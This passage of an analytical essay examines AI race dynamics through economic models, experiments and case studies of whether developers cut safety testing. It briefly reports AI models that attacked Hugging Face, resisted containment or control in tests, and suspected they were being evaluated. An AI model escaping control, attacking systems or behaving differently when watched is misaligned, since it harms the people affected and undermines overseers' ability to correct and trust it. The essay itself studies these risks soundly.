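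The answer also changes if the careless firm bears the damage itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that can skip safety to save money and move faster, but assumes that only they bear the resulting risk. This assumption fits a faulty product that ruins its maker better than an AI system that escapes everyone's control. If the risk falls only on the careless firm, a careful rival has some reason to wait for that firm to fail.

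### Stopping a race when firms can watch each other

The firms in the older models choose once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm improves its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes given that it hasn't yet, depends on how advanced the leader is. It drops to zero once both firms stop, because in this model the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it.

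A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which further work would raise its profits with the hazard rate. If another month of work would raise its profits by 5% and the hazard is 3% a month, it continues. Once the hazard reaches 5%, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can't push the technology past a fixed ceiling, which is the point where a firm would stop even if it could count on its rival's technology staying where it was. Either firm can therefore stop there, knowing that the other will see this and also want to stop. The floor is the point where a monopolist would have stopped.

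A limit isn't necessarily safe, though. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms stop after about 1.0 units of time if they split the market evenly whatever they do. If better technology wins a larger share, the limit can rise to about 3.5 units, by which time the hazard rate is more than two and a half times as high.

A race is more dangerous when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Suppose each firm learns this only after a random delay. The firm that stops first then loses ground while its rival races on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone, though equilibria in which both stop also exist. If the delay is short, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, but the expected overshoot past the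 ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, whereas disaster would strike a continuing race after an average of one unit. The required delay is so long because stopping safely is worth more than eight times as much to the firms as racing on.

Mistrust does more damage in the same example, where each firm fears that its rival will never stop. With an average delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if a firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between about 9% and 17%, the firms could either stop immediately or race until disaster. Above about 17%, two firms that are willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

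Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm when trust is low, because a firm may be tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together when the news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With delays between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement breaks down and they race to ruin. Below about 0.6 units, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first and expect the rival to follow.

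### Leaders that wait and followers that catch up

Real developers can slow down, or pause and then resume, instead of stopping permanently. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and adds a safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or society's preparedness. The threshold rises at a steady speed, g, which is slower than firms can race. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, so the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as the threshold.

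Each firm's profits rise by α per unit of its own capability and fall by β per unit of its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, each firm's profits therefore grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that races while its rival paces gains (1 − g)α. These two quantities are the cutoffs for the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous a race from the safety threshold would be.

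With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Any case for slowing them down has to rest on harm to other people, which the model leaves out.

From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither wants to slow down if its rival never will. Above 1, pacing is the only equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favour pacing.

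Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it, race a little further and then wait, or race on. In one example, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. The leader advances at half speed while the follower races, and they draw level at 0.30 after 0.2 units of time. Both then pace. If the follower slowed down instead, the leader would have less reason to wait, because catching up would take longer.

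A careful company whose rival has just released a better model is the follower. On this account, it can race to match the rival's capability without breaking any pattern of restraint, and it is up to the rival, as the leader, to slow down first. But if safety is far enough behind, the leader prefers to keep racing even when the hazard is high.

This advice depends heavily on the assumption that only the most advanced model creates danger. If so, a follower adds no risk by racing until it catches up. Like the argument from marginal risk, this assumption is more plausible for misuse than for misalignment. The firms also do not control the safety threshold, so the strategy does not justify a follower cutting its own precautions.

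Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a developer deploys a model a fixed time after building it, and that until then the model is hidden from the rival, earns nothing and creates no risk. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is moderate, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Otherwise both race, although both would prefer that they both pace, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

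With the profit figures above, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a longest workable delay of about 0.6 units of time. By then, a cheating firm's hidden lead would raise its profits by about 84% compared with pacing. Outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models could shorten the delay, so Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

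*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that knowing more about rivals is dangerous, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that it helps. The papers differ in what firms can do with the knowledge. It does harm if firms can only use it to decide how much safety to give up, but it makes restraint easier if they can use it to catch a rival breaking a pattern of restraint and respond.

### What a month of delay is worth

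These models describe the conditions under which restraint is possible, but not in months or percentages that a company could recognise. Gan (2026) tries to do so in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper is a single-author preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, and its inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates of real companies' prospects. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of it.

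The model covers a "takeoff period", from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, three labs that each use 50% for capability research get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

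Delay gives safety research time to make every later stage less dangerous, but it also exposes people for longer to systems that are already dangerous. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from taking one month longer. If V is 1%, another month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

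A racing lab accepts the extra month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less profits are worth if they arrive a month later. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it.

Suppose one of three labs considers arriving a month later. Its own models account for a third of the industry's hazard, so it lowers the total by only V/3, or V/N with N labs. It bears the full loss from discounting, r, and loses a further κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance at the prize falls. Delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least the sum of these two losses. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

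With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, discounting and the lab's failure to count the whole hazard contribute 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5%. A racing lab will therefore accept a month of delay only if it removes at least about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, the labs' relative positions don't change and the labs together count the whole hazard, so they should accept another month whenever it removes at least 0.25%.

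The best shared rule for the labs stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the chance still falls to 47%.

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that behaviour, and the 8.3% isn't evidence that real companies are this reluctant to wait. With this κ, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of 33%. That may be too high in a market where the lead has changed about every seven weeks, but commercial leadership can last longer than a lead on a benchmark.

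### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs holds back and the others respond as they like. All three start at 50% research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab holds back | Chance if all three do | Share of the full reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
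| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan emphasises how much less one lab achieves than a common rule. That is true, but cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57% would still be a remarkable result for one company. The cost to that company depends on how far it goes. If it almost stops, at 0.06%, Gan's formulas imply that its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1% and that it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff. At 10%, it keeps a 19% chance and loses only about 2%, because a better chance of survival nearly makes up for the worse chance of winning. (Gan doesn't report these costs, and they would look worse if the danger were smaller.)

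The rivals slow down in all three rows, but they could speed up in other cases. When one lab holds back, the others become more likely to win. This gives them reason to slow down, because they have more to lose in a catastrophe and a further improvement in their odds adds proportionally less to what they already expect. But a lab with a small chance of winning can also gain more from an extra month's lead as its odds approach even, which is a reason to speed up. For small changes from an equal start, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab has without it, and speed up if it is less.

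With two labs that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, the value in Gan's scenario, so a small act of restraint produces no response. With five it is 15. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that competitors should slow in response to a credible commitment may therefore depend on the prize and the number of rivals. A company that hopes others will follow its restraint has a better chance when it has only one rival.

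### Audits, open research and smaller risks

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. It could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. But the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer development makes speed less risky. Under a common rule with the same share of computing power for safety, the chance would be 4.1%.

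Open research has a much larger effect in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research adds. They would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real releases are much less open. A company that publishes a model's weights months after building it, and keeps its next model private, still has a head start. Foreign rivals can also read its findings.

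The results also depend on how dangerous the takeoff period is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, Gan's model can't produce the assumed 50% research share, because discounting and the uncounted hazard would push labs beyond it even with no prize to win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but someone who accepts such figures shouldn't rely on the 75% results.

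### What the models leave out

In these models, a firm gains mostly by being more capable or arriving earlier. They leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product, though such customers could change a firm's best choice. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival races earns $2 billion by holding back and $4 billion by racing too. If banks and hospitals would pay it an extra $3 billion for being the safer supplier, it would earn more by holding back. In Gan's model, the labs' payoffs exclude revenue from customers during the takeoff period.

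Law can change the game in a similar way. A fine or damages claim that cost a racing firm $3 billion would make restraint the better choice in that table whatever the other firm did. Reputation matters too, because a developer that breaks a promise may lose staff or its rivals' trust. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of trust covers part of this, but the firms in it can't earn trust by keeping smaller promises first.

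"Racing" also combines decisions that a real company can make separately. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, and alignment research does involve one when it competes for computing power. But removing a filter that blocks requests about chemical weapons wouldn't do much to speed up the next AI model, though it might win some customers. So a race model in which reducing safety speeds up progress can't justify lowering safeguards that barely slow development.

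Finally, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's papers and in Gan's agree on how likely disaster is, but real developers don't. Suppose that Firm A puts the chance of disaster at 40% and Firm B at 10%. Firm A would hold back if Firm B did. But Firm B expects $7.2 billion from racing alone and $6 billion from mutual restraint, so it races. If Firm A knows this, its best reply is to race too, even though it believes both would be better off holding back. Promises and monitoring wouldn't help, because Firm B would race even if it were sure that Firm A would hold back. Firm A would have to convince Firm B that the danger is greater than it thinks, or find some other way to make racing less profitable.

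## Whether developers have cut safety to keep up

Race models assume that a firm takes fewer precautions when a rival gets close. A hurried launch doesn't prove this, though critics of the AI companies often cite one as proof. Companies hurry launches for other reasons too, and a company can respond to a rival without cutting its safety work.

### A test with three parts

A case shows that competition reduced safety only if the developer responded to a rival's move by shortening, weakening or dropping a safety step that it would otherwise have left unchanged.

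Showing that a company reacted to a rival is fairly easy, because companies often talk about their competitors. Showing that it cut safety work is harder, since outsiders seldom know how much testing it had planned. Showing that the rival caused the cut is hardest, because we can't observe the same launch without the rival. An internal document that gives the rival as the reason for a cut would be strong evidence. Testimony from people who took part in the decision is weaker, particularly if they are anonymous, and a launch date close to a rival's is weaker still.

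Other explanations can fit the same facts. Software may now do in a day what testers used to do by hand in a month. The company may judge that a new model adds too little risk to need a full report. Or managers may want to meet a date they chose for another reason, such as a conference or a share sale.

The test will also miss some real cases, so failing it doesn't prove that competition did no harm. Steady pressure from several competitors could shorten every round of testing by a few days without any single release causing it, and companies have little reason to record this.

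In the table, "documented" means the company's own statements or internal papers establish the point, "reported" means journalists' sources say so, and "inferred" means only timing or context suggests it.

| Case | Did the developer react to a rival? | Did it cut a safety step? | Did the rival's move cause the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google launches Bard after ChatGPT, 2023 | Documented | Faster reviews documented; overruled objections reported | Reported, with support from an internal document |
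| OpenAI shortens testing, April 2025 | Documented in general terms | Shorter testing documented; OpenAI denies a loss of safety | Reported; OpenAI gives another reason |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card, April 2025 | Inferred | Documented, for the report only | No evidence |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, 2025 | Documented in general terms | Documented, for the report only | Inferred |
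| xAI releases Grok 4 six weeks before its model card, 2025 | Inferred | Documented, for the report only | Inferred |
| OpenAI managers speed up testing, 2026 | No evidence | Reported second-hand | No evidence |
| Anthropic and OpenAI launch models within hours of each other, September 2026 | Inferred | No evidence | No evidence |
| Staff at both companies fear for safety, November 2026 | No evidence | Feared for the future | No evidence |

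### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google had its own chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but had kept them to limited trials. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because mistakes would do more damage to its reputation.

Within weeks Google changed course. The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 it reported that an internal presentation on new AI products included plans for a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews.

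Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. According to the Times, two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made false and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible-innovation group, had overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

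The best evidence that a rival's release changed a developer's safety practices comes from Google. In the weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google was still defending its caution to its own staff. By January 2023, it had a plan for faster reviews as part of its response to ChatGPT. Google very likely would not have made the same change that January if ChatGPT had flopped.

The case is weaker as evidence of danger. Bard's known faults were mostly false and embarrassing answers, and Google limited access with a waiting list. The reviews dealt with fairness and accuracy. They didn't test for help with biological weapons or for agents escaping their sandbox, which developers now check when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

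### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

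OpenAI did not deny that testing took less time. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The report also raised a concern that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical.

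Both accounts could be partly right. Automated tests can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, so a shorter testing period may cover as much. But someone looking for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of yet still needs time, as the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, wrote when o3 came out that it had done its own evaluation in a relatively short time. Automation inside OpenAI doesn't explain why an outside group should get less time than it would like.

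OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 by writing on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He didn't say which ones, or whether OpenAI would cut testing to do so. There is good evidence that OpenAI sped up because of a competitor and that it spent less time on testing, but the evidence linking the two comes from anonymous sources.

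### Missing and late safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model wasn't at the frontier, so it wouldn't get a separate one. The stated reason concerns risk, and no public evidence shows that a competitor's release prompted the decision. The decision was still questionable, because a model well behind the frontier in capability can have safety problems that customers would want to know about. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models that summer, it found GPT-4.1 much more willing than o3 to help with clearly harmful requests.

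Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a similar report, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. She also said that Google was launching models more often to keep up with the industry.

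Her remark shows that competition affected Google's pace, but not that the report was late because the model was early. TechCrunch also noted that Google had published no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. This weakens the explanation that only experimental models went without one, and makes it less likely that any particular rival caused the delay. Google may have got out of the habit of writing these reports on time.

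xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, to criticism from researchers at rival companies, and its model card is dated August 20. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI was certainly trying to overtake its competitors, but nothing shows that it would have published the card sooner if they had been further behind.

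In all three cases the company omitted or delayed a report, which is different from skipping a test. Publication is itself a safety step, because it lets outsiders find mistakes before many people rely on the model. But writing a report rarely delays a launch by more than a few weeks, and a company that has finished its tests could publish rough results, so competition explains a shortened test better than a missing report. Companies may also leave out results that are unflattering or would help a competitor.

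### Deadlines, simultaneous launches and worried staff in 2026

Several accounts from autumn 2026 describe similar pressures, but none shows that a particular rival caused a developer to cut safety. *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper МК, relays a New York Times investigation into the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Two employees had reportedly warned managers that the company wasn't controlling its new models well enough during tests. Managers wanted faster tests to meet planned release dates, and the company added no further protections in response to the warnings. An OpenAI representative said the company now takes all reports of vulnerabilities seriously.

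If this is accurate, OpenAI cut a safety step, and the consequences were worse than any that Bard caused. But the account attributes this to a deadline and doesn't include OpenAI's reason for setting it, which may have been a competitor, investors or a promise to customers. A second-hand summary is also weak evidence of exactly what the managers asked for.

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra. Days earlier, the heads of both companies had called for AI development to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* notes the tension between those warnings and the launches, and the pressure on both companies to earn returns on huge investments while low-cost models, particularly Chinese ones, compete for their customers. Anthropic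 was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The timing is poor evidence of a safety cut. If OpenAI brought its announcement forward by a few hours because of Anthropic, it cut at most a few hours of testing. If both companies had aimed at that date for weeks, they might have cut more, but there is no report that either shortened a test. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had the same safeguards as its flagship, Fable, in cybersecurity, biology and AI model design. It also said that Opus 5.5 did better on its alignment tests than any model it had tested before, though it acknowledged that the model often suspected it was being tested.

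The launches show that neither company treated its own call for a slowdown as a reason to hold back a finished product. But a company can consistently want everyone to train new frontier models more slowly and still sell a cheaper version of an existing one.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute inside both companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills, an Axios reporter, about unreleased models that had become difficult, and in some tests impossible, to contain or control. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees who knew what a release would involve feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

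The allegation became stronger as other outlets repeated it. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, staff accuse management of putting the drive to win the technology race above safety. Mills, however, reports a fear about what executives will do for profit. Profit and the race are connected, since a company that falls behind loses customers. But a company might also release an unsafe model to earn money when it has no close competitor, so the fear isn't evidence of a response to a rival.

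An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profits. After Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company wouldn't speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough in the safety of its models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

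OpenAI gave more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, six days before the Axios article. The company says that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI says that these rules slow its releases, and it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It introduced the rules after the Hugging Face attack, although competition had not eased, so a bad enough incident can evidently make a company more cautious even while it is racing its rivals. Outsiders can't easily judge how much more cautious OpenAI has become, because only OpenAI has described how the rules work.

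Staff worries are also a biased sample. Employees are more likely to call a reporter when managers cut a test short than when a test runs to schedule, so leaks tend to make cuts look more common than they are. But confidentiality agreements and valuable shares give employees good reasons to keep quiet.

### People playing an AI race

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the researcher sees every decision and what came before it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online game in which each player ran a company competing with the other's to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

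In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would pick. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The player whose company was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

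A player who chose Unsafe risked losing all their points in a setback at the end of the game, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Because the prize is large, a player who expects the opponent to be careful has a strong reason to be slightly less careful. If two players choose Safe throughout a nine-round game, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even with the maximum risk at 90%. The other gets less than 9. The stronger firm in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, giving up only as much safety as it must to win.

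Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Players in the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and their choices between gambles barely predicted how they played.

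The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. So people did respond to risk, but they didn't distinguish between a high risk and a very high one.

The most interesting results come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.64 in one version of the full statistical model and 0.61 in another. If a player in an average position had just chosen Safe and otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, an effect of that size would raise the chance to about 65%.

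This is the closest thing in the experiment to matching a rival's lower safety, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the coefficient was only 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from pairs that settled into mutual Unsafe play early on, rather than from players reacting to their opponent's latest move.

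The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. So falling behind may tempt a player who has been careful so far, but it doesn't seem to make everyone less careful.

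Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. Fernández Domingos and Han used this pattern, and how players appeared to react to opponents, to model a population in which successful strategies spread. When payoffs strongly determine which strategies spread, the winning strategy at 10% risk is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The model fits the real players best when payoffs matter very little and people often change strategies at random, so it is better at explaining why some strategies could survive than at predicting what people do.

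Every participant in the experiment had a competitor, which is a bigger limitation for anyone asking whether competition causes unsafe development. Without a group that played alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from the race and how much from the higher payoff for choosing Unsafe. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm people who had no say in its release. The participants were members of the public recruited online, who had no safety staff, regulator or reputation to worry about. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as the causal effect of one round on the next.

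### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human players. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model and found that the models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds.

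| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human rate but played very differently. Humans' choices depended mainly on the opponent's last move, which hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to humans in its dependence on the opponent's last move, though it chose Unsafe less than half as often as humans did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is closer to what an economist would recommend than how the humans played.

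A short description in the prompt could change the results greatly, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how safe the models are or how safely their developers behave. When Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they were playing had a large appetite for risk instead of a small one, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In humans, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

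The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues checked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same check for the seven models in the comparison, some of which are much more capable, so it's unclear how well those seven understood the game.

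Adding competitors did not reliably make the models choose Unsafe more often. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the games don't cleanly test the theory that a more crowded race is more dangerous. The study is more useful as a warning to people who use language models to simulate AI races than as evidence about AI companies.

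### Races to publish in biology

Structural biology offers evidence from real professionals with careers at stake. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality. One of these is resolution, which measures how fine a detail the experimental data can show and doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper is.

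Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to find out whether competition leads to worse work. They estimated how important each project looked before it began by predicting its future citations from facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

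The promising projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. This large drop affected the proteins that other researchers most wanted to use.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality dropped for important proteins because they are harder to work on. Adjusting for difficulty made little difference. They then compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive government money to map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The drop in quality was smaller for the structural-genomics groups, but it should have been just as steep if difficulty explained it.

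In a survey of researchers in several fields, Hill and Stein also randomly varied how much competition the researchers believed a project faced. Those who believed it faced a lot of competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is more direct causal evidence than any of the AI cases provide, except perhaps Google's, although survey answers may differ from what people do in the laboratory.

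Teams in structural biology usually can't see how far their competitors have got, so they hurry in case one is about to publish. AI companies are in a similar position. They keep their best models private for months, so they too may rush to beat a release that they only suspect is coming. This could reduce testing even when no rival has made a move, and the effect would be almost impossible to detect from launch dates.

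In biology, other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by redoing the work, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A company can withdraw a faulty AI model too, but it can't undo a cyberattack. This should make AI developers more careful than biologists if they expect to suffer the consequences themselves, but it does little to restrain them if they expect other people to. AI companies also have customers, regulators and security teams who may object to hasty work before it reaches the public.

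### What experts think of the race

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical and affordable precautions, their average estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk in the study.

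These scores are experts' opinions about the size of a danger. The definition they read described competition as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who doubted that link could give the risk a low score, but the survey had no separate question about whether the link exists. A high score therefore can't confirm that companies have cut safety because of their rivals.

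The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some participants put themselves forward, and people rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. When everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not in the top five. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

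### Where the causal link is documented

Google's response to ChatGPT comes closest to passing all three parts of the test, because the company's own plans connect faster reviews to the competition. OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 are a plausible second case. The company confirmed them, and Altman had said that a rival was speeding up OpenAI's releases, but only anonymous sources say that competition led to the shorter tests. For the late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the link is inferred from companies' general eagerness to keep up. For GPT-4.1 and the events of 2026, there isn't enough evidence even for that inference. Anthropic did remove its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, but that is different from shortening its tests.

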